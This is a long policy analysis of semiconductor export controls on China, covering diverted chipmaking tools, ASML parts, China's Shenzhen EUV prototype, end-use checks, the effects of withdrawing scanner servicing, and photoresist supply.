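Samsung and SK Hynix were storing their used machines, perhaps also because they feared resale to Russia. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the two had halted sales, and one source told it that some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia, according to Mobile World Live. Samsung said it followed American export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*.

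A single anonymous source is thin evidence for the resales, and nobody accused the two companies of breaking any rule. The halt shows how sellers behave when they can't tell where a machine will go after its first sale. The two companies held back even machines they could probably have sold lawfully.

### ASML parts for an institute with military ties

The Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that an ASML component had gone to the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. The Chongqing institute describes itself in brochures as home to China's only national laboratory for military computer chips, according to Techzine. Nieuwsuur also found that ASML had delivered a DUV lithography machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy in February 2024.

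*Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* explains that journalists could find these deliveries because they appear at least partly in Chinese trade data. ASML said it could not confirm the report but obeyed all export laws, so anything it had sold either had a licence or did not need one. The Dutch government said that not every component requires a licence. On that account, the delivery to the institute was legal and exposed a gap in the controls.

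Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, called the Nieuwsuur report reckless. It argued that the Dutch state has neither the staff nor the expertise to vet every part of a lithography machine, and that supplying a replacement part is not the same as providing an advanced military capability. Both points are fair. A spare part usually restores what a machine could already do. But a government can check who receives a part without vetting every part, and the name of a military institute should have prompted questions. An end-user rule for parts would need only the buyer's name and address, which every shipment already has.

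### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The most important case involving used parts is China's prototype EUV lithography machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team completed it in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

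#### Where the parts came from

The same two people said the project was salvaging components from older ASML machines and getting parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. One of the two and another source said the prototype used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

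Reuters found public listings on Alibaba Auction, a Chinese sales site, showing that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. The listings don't prove that the Shenzhen project bought any of it, and Reuters relies on anonymous sources for that link.

A separate group of about 100 recent graduates was taking apart and copying components from both EUV and DUV machines, the sources said. A camera filmed each desk, and workers earned a bonus for reassembling a component. It is unclear where the EUV components came from, since ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. They might have come from a supplier's surplus stock or a retired machine abroad, or been stolen. Nobody has publicly identified a part by its serial number, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

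The older machines that China owns are DUV models. They could supply precise wafer stages, sensors, control electronics and vibration damping, or at least good examples to copy, but not the light source or mirrors that EUV needs, because DUV tools use lasers and glass lenses. This is an inference from how the two technologies work, but it fits what the sources said about the project's difficulties.

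#### Whether anyone broke the law

The legal position is uncertain because it depends on the components' origin, which is also uncertain. If a Japanese company or dealer exported a listed component without a licence, it violated Japanese law. If someone removed the component from a Nikon machine that had been in a Chinese fab for ten years, Japan's export rules may not have applied. The auctions of old ASML equipment may also have been lawful, unless a machine was subject to American rules on transfers within a country or to a condition in its original licence.

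A register of modules would help trace parts that come from a cooperating dealer, vendor or fab abroad. It would help much less with parts from scanners auctioned inside China, because the buyer could take a scanner apart without reporting it.

#### What the parts made possible

Second-hand parts saved the project time, but it depended at least as much on people. The sources said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' knowledge. Controls on goods could not have blocked that knowledge, because the engineers carried it in memory. Some recruits worked under false names, and signing bonuses in the wider Chinese programme to attract chip experts started at about $420,000.

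The controls seem to have worked best on optics. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers struggled to obtain optical systems like those of ASML's German supplier, Zeiss. Zeiss makes the mirrors for a small number of known machines, and each takes months to produce, so few reach a second-hand market. An institute in Changchun found a way to get EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

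A machine that generates light is still far from one a fab can use every day. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the light source would need enough power, good reliability and little contamination. The scanner must also align each layer with the last to within a few nanometres, over thousands of wafers, with few stoppages. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared in 2019.

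China can move faster because it knows the technology works and has examples to study. The Chinese government aimed to get working chips from the prototype in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A working chip in 2028 would not mean that China could produce chips at a useful cost.

Later reports have not changed this picture much. In July 2026 Reuters still described the prototype as years from production. In October a Chinese start-up demonstrated an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production scanners use about 250 watts or more. If throughput were proportional to power, a scanner that exposes 125 wafers an hour at 250 watts would expose seven or eight at 15 watts. The domestic share may matter more than the power, because a source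 with few foreign parts would be harder to stop with component controls. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was also cautious about China's progress in October.

Salvage also works better for one machine than for many. A laboratory can build a prototype around a stage from one old scanner and a sensor from another. A company building 20 identical scanners a year would need 20 matching sets of parts, plus spares for each machine. It would have to make the parts itself or find a regular supplier, and a regular supplier is much easier to notice than a few auction purchases. The team of graduates with cameras over their desks suggests the project's leaders understand this.

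### Which type recurs

| Type | Cases | Legal position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools outside the list | Used Japanese steppers; ASML's 1980i scanners | Lawful | Traders and sales figures |
| Unlisted buyers | Angstrem-T before 2016; SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn before December 2024; Huali | Lawful, as far as anyone has shown | Company data, ownership records, press reports |
| Transfer after delivery | SMIC's linked fabs, where sharing is suspected | Probably illegal if it happened | Physical layout and inference |
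| Third countries | Bruchhausen; Applied Materials; reported resales to Russia | Illegal in the first two cases, unclear in the last | Court and company records; one anonymous source for the resales |
| Parts | Russian spares; the Chongqing institute; the Shenzhen prototype | Mixed or unclear | Trade data and anonymous sources |

Sales to unlisted buyers are the most common kind of leak and account for by far the most money. They nearly always depend on a gap in the list of controlled tools as well. An unlisted buyer can get an etcher that only a few Chinese fabs are barred from buying, but not an EUV scanner, which no company in China may have.

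A countrywide rule would therefore close the most common gap, but it would burden ordinary chipmakers, as discussed earlier. It would not have prevented the Applied Materials shipments, which already needed a licence. It would also do little about parts already in China, which the prototype suggests will become more important as bans on whole machines get stricter.

### What an end-use check can find

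Governments often guard against diversion with end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether a machine is where it should be and is being used as the licence allows. In China, American officials need the authorities' permission for each visit. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

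Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a company on its Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days. Being listed makes exports to the company more difficult, and after another 60 days BIS can move it to the Entity List. The threat gives Chinese authorities a reason to admit inspectors, but a fab still has months to prepare.

Inspections work best on large machines that are hard to move. If an owner has moved an immersion scanner to another city, they can't easily bring it back for an inspection, because reinstalling it would take weeks. An empty space where the scanner should be is therefore valuable evidence. Cleaning tools and furnaces are easier to move or to replace with a similar model, so the inspector has to compare serial numbers.

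Checking how a tool is used is much harder than checking where it is, because older and advanced production lines share many tools. At SMIC's linked fabs, an inspector could find every imported tool where its paperwork placed it, even as wafers moved between the fabs across a bridge.

The tool's own logs could also reveal undeclared production. Suppose an older line starts 10,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 20 passes through a certain group of etchers. The etchers' logs should record about 200,000 passes a month. If they record 280,000, the other 80,000 came from something else, perhaps 2,000 more complicated wafers that need 40 passes each. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as test wafers or repeated work, but the inspector would know to ask about the extra passes. A fab that wanted to hide the extra wafers would try to keep the logs private, so access to them would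 have to be a condition of the original sale.

The House committee's 2025 report proposes that toolmakers carry out such inspections regularly and sell only to the final user of a machine. But toolmakers would be reporting on their own customers, who could respond by buying elsewhere. The arrangement would also miss any machine its first owner had resold.

None of these cases is known to have begun with an end-use check. People inside the Shenzhen project talked to journalists, toolmakers gave Congress their sales figures, and Nieuwsuur used trade data. The committee also wants to pay whistleblowers, including people in China, for information about serious violations. Judging by these cases, such payments may be a better use of money than many more escorted end-use checks, although anyone in China who accepted the offer would be at grave personal risk.

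### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The known cases are skewed toward leaks that outsiders can find. Large sales by public companies are easy to find because they publish their revenue by country and keep orderly records. American cases are also easier to find because BIS publishes its settlements. A sale between two private Chinese companies may leave no trace that a foreign journalist or official could find.

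If outsiders learn of half of all large lawful purchases but only one in 20 hidden transfers, ten known purchases and one known transfer would imply 20 of each. The true rates are unknown, so readers can't use the table to estimate how common each type is. The table is better evidence of which gaps have existed than of which is largest.

Many who describe these gaps also want particular policies. The House committee and McGuire favour much broader controls, and SemiAnalysis argued for them in the same article that estimated Huawei's purchases. ASML and its defenders have sales to protect. The most reliable facts are those that someone disclosed against their own interest, such as Applied Materials' admissions, and those that others can check, such as the auction listings.

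Journalists also focus on Huawei, SMIC and ASML because readers care about them, and governments focus on suspected military suppliers. Hardly anyone is looking for a private owner who buys one old stepper and a few furnaces. The absence of a known Fab A is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Angstrem-T is the closest known case, and it attracted attention largely because a state bank had lent it so much money.

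## Withdrawing service and spare parts

Outsiders can still affect a machine inside a fab by refusing to maintain it. Most proposals to do this target the immersion scanners in China. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), citing an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), puts their number at about 343 in early 2026, of which 270 are ASML's NXT:1980i. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 179 of that model in 2024 and 2025 for more than €11.6 billion, though nobody can check this from ASML's published figures. If the estimate is right, more than half the fleet is less than three years old. It is unclear how many of the machines are running.

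### What keeps a scanner running

A fab's own technicians can do a scanner's day-to-day maintenance, such as changing filters, refilling the laser with gas and printing test patterns to check focus and alignment. More specialised maintenance is due about every six months, and Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that ASML often does this work on site.

The laser wears out fastest. It makes light by sending an electrical discharge through gas up to 6,000 times a second, and each discharge slightly erodes the electrodes. Laser makers rate each discharge chamber for tens of billions of pulses, which a busy machine can use up in roughly one to three years. The maker then replaces the chamber with a new or rebuilt one. A laser for immersion lithography has two of these chambers, and its optical modules also degrade.

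The projection lens lasts much longer. Ultraviolet light slowly changes the glass, but the scanner's software can correct for small changes. If the lens is badly damaged, only Zeiss can make another to the original design.

The wafer stages, which carry wafers under the lens at high speed, depend on position sensors accurate to a fraction of a nanometre. A scanner with a failing sensor may keep running but align layers less accurately. The immersion hood, which holds water in place beneath the lens, can also wear, and a worn hood leaves droplets that cause defects.

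After replacing any of these modules, engineers have to recalibrate the scanner, because each module has its own small errors. They use service software and reference data that the vendor controls. A skilled outsider can work out some of the procedures by experiment, but a mistake may halt production for days.

| What the scanner needs | How often | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, gas, cleaning, test exposures | Days to months | The fab, using ordinary suppliers |
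| Laser chambers and laser optics | Every few years, or sooner in heavy use | Cymer or Gigaphoton |
| Wafer stages, sensors, immersion hood | When they wear or fail | ASML if new, dealers or dismantled scanners if used |
| Projection lens | Rarely | ASML and Zeiss if new, a matching scanner if used |
| Calibration after a major repair | After each repair | ASML, or experienced former engineers with difficulty |
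| Updates to the control software | Occasionally | ASML |

ASML and its suppliers are therefore the only source of new lenses, new stages and official software. Others can provide nearly everything else, though perhaps more slowly or less well.

No part of a furnace gives its vendor as much control over the machine as ASML has over a scanner. Industrial suppliers in several countries, including China, make the parts that wear out, and a workshop that replaces the controller no longer needs the vendor's software updates.

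### Three fabs that lost American engineers

American toolmakers have twice withdrawn from Chinese fabs on a large scale. The first time was in 2018, when Fujian Jinhua was preparing to make DRAM, the main working memory in computers, with technology from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. The American memory maker Micron accused both companies of stealing its trade secrets. The US Commerce Department announced on 29 October that it was putting Jinhua on the Entity List. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled out their engineers within days, and UMC suspended its work on the project.

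Jinhua had planned to process 60,000 wafers a month in its first phase, but was still installing tools and running trials. Press reports in early 2019 said it expected to halt production that March. There are no reliable public figures for how many wafers it had processed by then. McGuire says the company "nearly went out of business". It survived, but it had lost its chance to become a large memory maker on the original schedule. An American judge acquitted it of the trade-secret charges in 2024.

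The second withdrawal followed the American rules of 7 October 2022, which restricted what US citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese fabs. According to McGuire, American companies stopped all maintenance at these fabs, on site and online. Several American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a flash memory maker, within about a week. YMTC later cut jobs and delayed a second plant.

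YMTC's existing plant kept running. Its output was about 100,000 wafers a month in late 2022 and about 130,000 two years later, according to outside industry estimates. Its products also improved, which anyone could check by buying the chips and taking them apart. In 2023 analysts found one on sale with 232 layers of memory cells, and in early 2025 they found one with more.

SMIC made and sold 7 nm chips in 2022, before the engineers left, and continued afterwards. Its total reported capacity, counted as 200 mm wafers, rose from about 714,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022 to 948,000 at the end of 2024. Most of that growth was in older chips, so it is weak evidence about the 7 nm lines. McGuire reports that SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm line, kept operating, expanded and improved its yields (the share of chips that work) while cut off from all American technology.

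### Why Jinhua stopped and the others went on

Jinhua lost its vendors while engineers were still installing and calibrating its tools, and a fab can't make a finished chip until every necessary tool is ready. YMTC and SMIC already had working lines, settled processes and their own technicians, who had watched the vendors' engineers for years. A fab with those advantages can postpone an upgrade or run a tool less precisely while it looks for a part.

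Jinhua had also relied on UMC for the recipe for its chips, and might have struggled without that help even if every machine had been perfectly serviced. It lost both its process partner and its toolmakers, so the effects of the two losses can't be separated.

YMTC and SMIC, by contrast, kept many of their foreign vendors. In October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other engineers could continue. McGuire testified in November 2025 that engineers from allied countries were still working at SMIC and Huawei sites. He also cites a finding by the House Select Committee on the CCP that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies to which American firms could not freely sell. Their total revenue from China rose by half over the same period.

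Some American technology also got through the export controls. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe an etch chamber that Lam could not export to China from its American factories. Lam could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab from its factory in Malaysia, as long as no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. The United States narrowed this route with new rules in December 2024.

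Money and advance warning also helped SMIC and YMTC. SMIC had been on the Entity List for almost two years when the engineers left, so it had time to prepare. YMTC received about $7 billion from state-backed investors soon afterwards. Jinhua also had state backing, but no established product to sell and almost no notice.

Forecasts that SMIC's lines would soon fail have mostly assumed a complete withdrawal that never happened. *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, stated that SMIC could not get service for its equipment for processes at 14 or 16 nm and below, and that this equipment needed service at least every six months. The six-month interval may be right, but engineers from allied countries were still at SMIC.

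In August 2024 the Dutch government reportedly planned to let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China, and to supply parts for them, expire at the end of the year (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that without maintenance and new parts these scanners might be inoperable by 2025. ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2025, so this forecast has not been properly tested.

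The American withdrawal shows that etching, deposition and inspection tools can keep running for years without the companies that made them. It is weaker evidence about scanners, because Chinese toolmakers can replace many of the American machines, while lithography "remains an uphill battle" (Cheng, Li and Tabeta, 2025, *Can China build its own ASML?*).

### Stockpiles, repair and upgrades

SMIC was reportedly stocking up on parts as early as 2020. Nobody outside the Chinese fabs knows how large their stocks are now. Trade statistics give the value of imported parts but not how many are still unused. A fab can also keep whole scanners as a source of parts, which may partly explain the purchases of 2024 and 2025.

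The evidence of independent repair is better. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC and other fabs have obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems through secondary markets. Some parts came from scanners that dealers had dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

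These repairs can leave a scanner better than it was when ASML delivered it. A newer stage may position wafers more precisely and vibrate less, so fewer wafers fail from misaligned layers. That matters most for multipatterning. According to Tom's Hardware, the rules let ASML do basic maintenance on the scanners but restrict upgrades that would significantly improve them. The independent engineers are making such upgrades instead.

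It is hard to enforce a rule that allows repairs but not upgrades. If a scanner's 2016 stage fails and the only working replacement dates from 2021, installing it both repairs and upgrades the scanner. To detect the upgrade, an inspector would need the old stage's serial number and measurements of the scanner's overlay before and after the work. Independent engineers have no duty to record the serial number or the measurements.

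Governments can also restrict software, as the United States did in December 2024 with software that could reconfigure scanners for multipatterning. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers have continued to build their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines.

Chinese scanners could eventually replace some of the fleet, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first ones. Planned output is small compared with the 95 DUV systems that China imported in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reports that delays at local suppliers have held back output this year. UBS analysts expect high-volume production within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top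 tool this decade*.

### How fast a fleet might decay

The following model is illustrative. Its failure rate is an assumption, because neither ASML nor the Chinese fabs publish the real one.

Suppose every scanner has five critical modules, and each module has a steady 5% annual rate of failure. Nobody can repair or replace a failed module. If any failure stops the whole scanner, the share still running after t years is

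share running = e^(−5 × 0.05 × t)

After four years the exponent is −1, so about 37% of the scanners still run. Of the 343 in China, that would be 126.

But a scanner that stops because its stage fails still has a working lens and laser. Under perfect cannibalisation, the fabs pool all their scanners and immediately move working modules to wherever they are needed. About 82% of each kind of module (e^−0.2) survives for four years, so the fabs can keep about 82% of the original number of scanners, or about 281, running without new parts. This is more than twice as many as would still be running without cannibalisation.

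Spares delay the decline. In a fleet of 100 scanners, about five of each module fail a year, so fabs with ten spares of each can replace every failure for about two years.

| Years without service | Any failure stops the tool | Perfect cannibalisation | Cannibalisation plus ten spares of each module per 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 37% | 82% | 90% |
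| 8 | 14% | 67% | 74% |

With 20 spares of each module, all 100 scanners would on average still be running after four years. Fabs could also stockpile whole scanners for parts. If Chinese fabs had stored the 89 scanners that CTS thinks they bought in 2025 instead of installing them, those could supply modules for the other 254 for about seven years.

Perfect cannibalisation is unrealistic. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers are separate companies that may not want to give up their machines for one another. Moving a stage or a lens takes time, can damage it and requires recalibration. But nearly four-fifths of the scanners in China's fleet are the same model, so many of their parts should be interchangeable.

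The result also depends heavily on the failure rate. At a failure rate of 20% a year for each module, 2% of the scanners would still run after four years if any failure stopped the tool, compared with 45% with perfect cannibalisation. If independent engineers could fix half of all failures, a 5% rate would in effect fall to 2.5%, and 61% of the scanners would still run without cannibalisation and 90% with it.

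New Chinese scanners could make up for slow losses but not fast ones. With a 5% rate and perfect cannibalisation, the fleet of 343 would lose about 17 machines in the first year, fewer than the 20 that China hopes to build in 2027. Without cannibalisation it would lose about 76. This comparison assumes that the Chinese scanners can do the same work as the machines they replace, which has not yet been shown.

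#### Parts that wear out on schedule

The model treats failures as random, which suits sensors and electronics better than laser chambers. Every chamber wears out with use, so moving chambers between scanners only delays when the last scanners stop. If a chamber lasts two years in normal production and the fleet's chambers are half worn on average when deliveries stop, the fabs could run all their scanners for one more year or half of them for two.

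Withdrawing laser parts is therefore the most likely way to have a quick effect. Keeping 343 scanners busy, each with two laser chambers, would take about 343 new or rebuilt chambers a year. A small workshop could not supply that many, but a determined Chinese laser company might learn to.

An American ban on laser parts would work only if Japan joined it, because Gigaphoton in Japan makes competing lasers for ASML's scanners. McGuire notes that toolmakers often design their machines to accept components from more than one supplier. Replacing a Cymer laser with a Gigaphoton one would be a large job, but many fabs would do it if the alternative was an idle scanner.

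Service and spare parts are already partly restricted. James reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most tools in China, but not with American spare parts. ASML's scanners there have kept running anyway. Fabs may have got laser parts from stocks or from Japan, or the restriction may cover fewer parts than Wennink's remark implies.

### Whether ending service would give the technology away

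FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, makes the boldest claim for a ban. Its *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) says that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years", but it gives no failure rates or figures for parts.

McGuire thinks that China probably couldn't keep operating its DUV scanners without ASML, and that its present 7 nm capacity would decline. If service continues, he expects China to keep that capacity for the foreseeable future, and Fedasiuk and Torres warn that the fleet could run indefinitely. Since these scanners print every advanced chip China makes, a ban on service could reduce output that a ban on sales can't affect.

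*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) argues that a ban would backfire, because Shanghai Aishengna, the company behind the new Chinese scanners, would be free to service the machines ASML had to abandon and study them part by part. According to the article, about 350 scanners are in operation in China, worth more than $25 billion. Its author is apparently the same person as Graphien, whose account of multipatterning appeared earlier.

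In this account, the machines' data would be worth even more than the machines. A scanner records how its parts behave, and ASML uses this data to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein says even the fabs can't see much of it. A Chinese toolmaker that gained access could learn which parts drift, which corrections work and what fails after a million wafers. It could then build scanners good enough to make the export controls pointless.

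Nikon makes immersion scanners that @lithos_graphein considers as good as ASML's, but it can't get them into advanced fabs. A Chinese newcomer would find it even harder as long as fabs could buy and run ASML's machines. This is another reason the article favours allowing some exports. It predicts that the chips China makes with them will become obsolete over time.

#### How each side can answer

Supporters of a ban can reply that China has had these scanners for years, and that the Shenzhen EUV project has already begun to take lithography machines apart. An engineer needs only one scanner to learn the shape of a part, and China has 343. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* called reverse engineering an important source of explicit knowledge (knowledge that people can write down) and used this as a reason to stop selling the machines. That argument would have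 been stronger before China owned so many.

Much of what ASML and Zeiss know also can't be learned from the machine. Examining a lens or a log of its errors does not reveal how Zeiss polished it. Gilli and colleagues stress the limits of reverse-engineering EUV scanners, and some of their reasoning should apply to immersion scanners, though these are simpler. The data would probably help Aishengna more with software, stages and reliability than with optics. This is an inference from what such logs usually contain, since ASML has not published a full description of them.

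@lithos_graphein's best answer is that engineers learn different things from one dismantled scanner than from a fleet of 350 in daily use. An engineer can copy a bearing from a single machine, but needs many machines and years of records to learn that one bearing in 50 fails early, and why. A company that takes over servicing the whole fleet gets those records and customers who have no other choice, and it is paid while it learns.

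ASML could reduce the risk by encrypting the logs and withdrawing its service software before it left. But the scanner needs some of this data to run, and anyone trying to read it would have unlimited time with the machine. It is unknown how long the protection would last.

The two sides also disagree about how soon China could build its own scanners. @lithos_graphein rejects the view that it could build the restricted ones by 2030 without help. If UBS is right that China will have its own machines in two to five years, keeping ASML's secrets until then is worth less. Keeping them may delay China by a decade if @lithos_graphein is right. The first Chinese scanners will provide some evidence once a fab has used them in production for about a year.

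The secrets would be lost permanently, but the loss of output would depend on which parts the fabs could still get. In the model, if a ban leaves laser parts available and the fabs can cannibalise scanners well, they lose less than a fifth of their scanners in four years. That is little gain for giving a competitor the whole fleet to study. The case is much stronger for a ban that includes laser parts from both suppliers, which could stop most of the scanners sooner. FDD Action's "few years" is plausible only under a ban like that, or if modules fail far more often than 5% a year.

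#### Making foreign engineers obey

If the MATCH Act led to American controls on servicing by companies in allied countries, the United States could in theory fine a company that ignored those controls, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

McGuire's proposal needs no new law. General Prohibition 10, an American export rule, already forbids people to service goods that they know were obtained in violation of export controls. McGuire wants the Commerce Department to declare that every advanced fab in China has probably acquired such goods or will make chips in violation of the rules. Any company, including Dutch and Japanese ones, would then need an American licence to service machines in those fabs. The Dutch government would probably object at least as strongly as it does to the bill.

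ASML has a lot of money at stake. James reports that service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Only part of that €2.8 billion came from China.

### What the vendor would no longer see

A ban would also remove ASML's engineers from the fabs. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, confirmed in July 2024 that the company had employees in its Chinese customers' plants, according to TrendForce. Without their observations, the scanner entries in the register described earlier would gradually go out of date.

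Orders for parts are useful evidence even without a visit. Laser chambers wear out with use, so a fab that orders twice as many as last year is probably making about twice as many exposures. An order for an immersion hood from a company that isn't supposed to own an immersion scanner would be even better evidence. A complete ban on parts sales would push these orders into the secondary market, where nobody has to report them.

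Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that ASML was servicing SMIC's scanners in 2022, yet the public learned about SMIC's 7 nm chips when analysts took one apart. ASML's engineers may not have known what the fab was making, or ASML may have had no duty to tell anyone. A vendor's access to a fab helps governments only if the vendor passes on what it sees, and there is little public evidence that ASML does so regularly.

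A licence could make such reports a condition of service. Before each visit, ASML would tell the Dutch authorities the scanner's serial number and location. Afterwards it would report the wafer count and any module that someone else had fitted. Chinese fabs would dislike this but might accept it to keep their scanners working. Beijing could forbid them from accepting it, which would have nearly the same effect as a ban on service.

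ASML could also supply major modules only in exchange for failed ones. A fab would have to hand over its old stage to get a new one, so it couldn't order extra stages to store or to upgrade other scanners. ASML could confirm two serial numbers at each exchange. Fabs already return many parts for reuse, so the system would need little new organisation. It would help monitor Fab B and limit its growth, but it would not affect existing stocks and would keep the scanners running. Governments that want to reduce Fab B's present output would also have to refuse parts, beginning with those for the laser.

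### Fab A's spare stepper

Withdrawing service would have little effect on Fab A. The vendor of a 30-year-old stepper may have stopped supporting it long ago, and independent engineers in several countries still repair such machines. At 1,000 wafers a month, the stepper would be idle much of the time, so its laser would also wear slowly.

Its weakness is that it has only one stepper and no others to take parts from. With the same five modules and 5% failure rate, the chance that the machine runs for four years without a breakdown is 37%. The owner could improve those odds by buying a second stepper of the same model and keeping it for parts. Fab A would then have to stop only if the same module failed twice. The chance that this doesn't happen to any of the five modules in four years is

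(e^−0.2 × 1.2)^5 ≈ 92%

This assumes that the stored modules stay in good condition and that someone at Fab A can fit them. The second stepper might cost about as much as the first, and buying it could lead one more dealer to wonder what the customer was building.

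## Photoresist, high-purity chemicals and gases

Fab A has to keep buying photoresist because every wafer uses some and it spoils within about a year, whereas the fab's owner could store a spare stepper for years. The fab also needs acids and gases, but most of these last longer than photoresist and have many other buyers.

### How photoresist works

Photoresist is a resin dissolved in a solvent, with a small amount of a light-sensitive compound. When the track spins the wafer, most of the liquid flies off and the solvent evaporates, leaving a thin solid film.

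In resists for mercury-lamp light (the i-line and the slightly longer-wavelength g-line), a light-sensitive compound keeps the resin from dissolving. Light turns the compound into an acid, and the developer can then wash the exposed resin away. Each photon changes one molecule at most, so these resists need a lot of light.

KrF resists need much less light because they amplify its effect. A photon frees a molecule of acid in the film. When the fab bakes the wafer after exposure, the acid cuts protective groups off the resin without being used up, so one molecule can make hundreds of cuts. The developer then dissolves the resin that has lost enough of its groups. But a few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralise the acid and spoil the pattern.

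Each wavelength needs its own resin because the light has to reach the bottom of the film. The novolak resin in i-line resists absorbs too much light at 248 nm, so KrF resists use polyhydroxystyrene instead. Polyhydroxystyrene contains benzene rings, which absorb 193 nm light, so ArF resists use acrylates. An immersion resist must also keep its acid from leaking into the water above it. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. Chance differences in where they land can break a printed line or join two together.

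Fabs need many resist formulas even for a single wavelength of light. *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (Shi 2026), a Chinese commentary on the resist trade, explains that logic and memory chips need different ArF resists, and that different layers of one chip may too. Suppliers have to balance fine detail, sensitivity to light and smooth edges, because improving one often makes another worse. They usually develop advanced resists with fabs, so a fab that loses its supplier can't simply switch to another company's product.

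### What one bad batch cost TSMC

On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B in Taiwan. According to TSMC, the supplier had treated one component abnormally, which created a "foreign polymer" in the photoresist. TSMC noticed only when the yield of its 12 nm and 16 nm wafers began to drift. The company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue in the first quarter and recover it in the second by making replacement wafers. In its annual report, TSMC reported a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million, from the contamination.

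Press reports said 10,000 to 30,000 wafers were ruined, but AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* notes that TSMC never confirmed this, and the figures look too low. Even with 30,000 wafers, the lost revenue would come to more than $18,000 each, several times the usual price of a 16 nm wafer then. At $5,000 each, the number would be about 110,000. If each wafer was coated once with 2 ml of the bad resist, about 220 litres ruined them all.

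TSMC had a reputable supplier, good records and plenty of test equipment. A fab that buys resist through intermediaries has less protection against a bottle that is old, mislabelled or has been kept too warm. Fab A's wider lines would tolerate more impurities than TSMC's, but metals in the resist could still ruin its transistors.

### Who makes resist and how long it keeps

Japanese companies dominate the photoresist market. According to Mizuho Bank, the business began with Kodak in the 1950s, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo started development in Japan in 1962, and JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu followed. Four Japanese companies held 72.5% of the world market in 2021, according to The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026). Estimates are higher for the newest resists. Shi puts the share of four Japanese companies at 90% for advanced resist, and TrendForce's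 *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) puts Japan's share at 95% for EUV resist.

Reliable market shares by company are hard to find for each type, but estimates exist of how much of each type China makes for itself. The lower estimates below come from an industry association and appear in *光刻材料全链条国产提速*, a July 2026 report by the brokerage Founder Securities. The higher estimates are Shi's. The shelf lives are typical of makers' data sheets and vary by product.

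| Resist | Main suppliers | Chinese-made share of Chinese use | Typical shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | Japanese, German, Korean and Chinese firms | 20–25%, or over 30% | About a year, kept cool |
| KrF | Mostly Japanese, with American, Korean and Chinese firms | About 3%, or over 15% | Six months to a year, refrigerated |
| ArF, dry and immersion | Mostly Japanese, with some American and Korean supply | Under 1% | About six months to a year, refrigerated |
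| EUV | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and a few others | No commercial supply | About six months, refrigerated |

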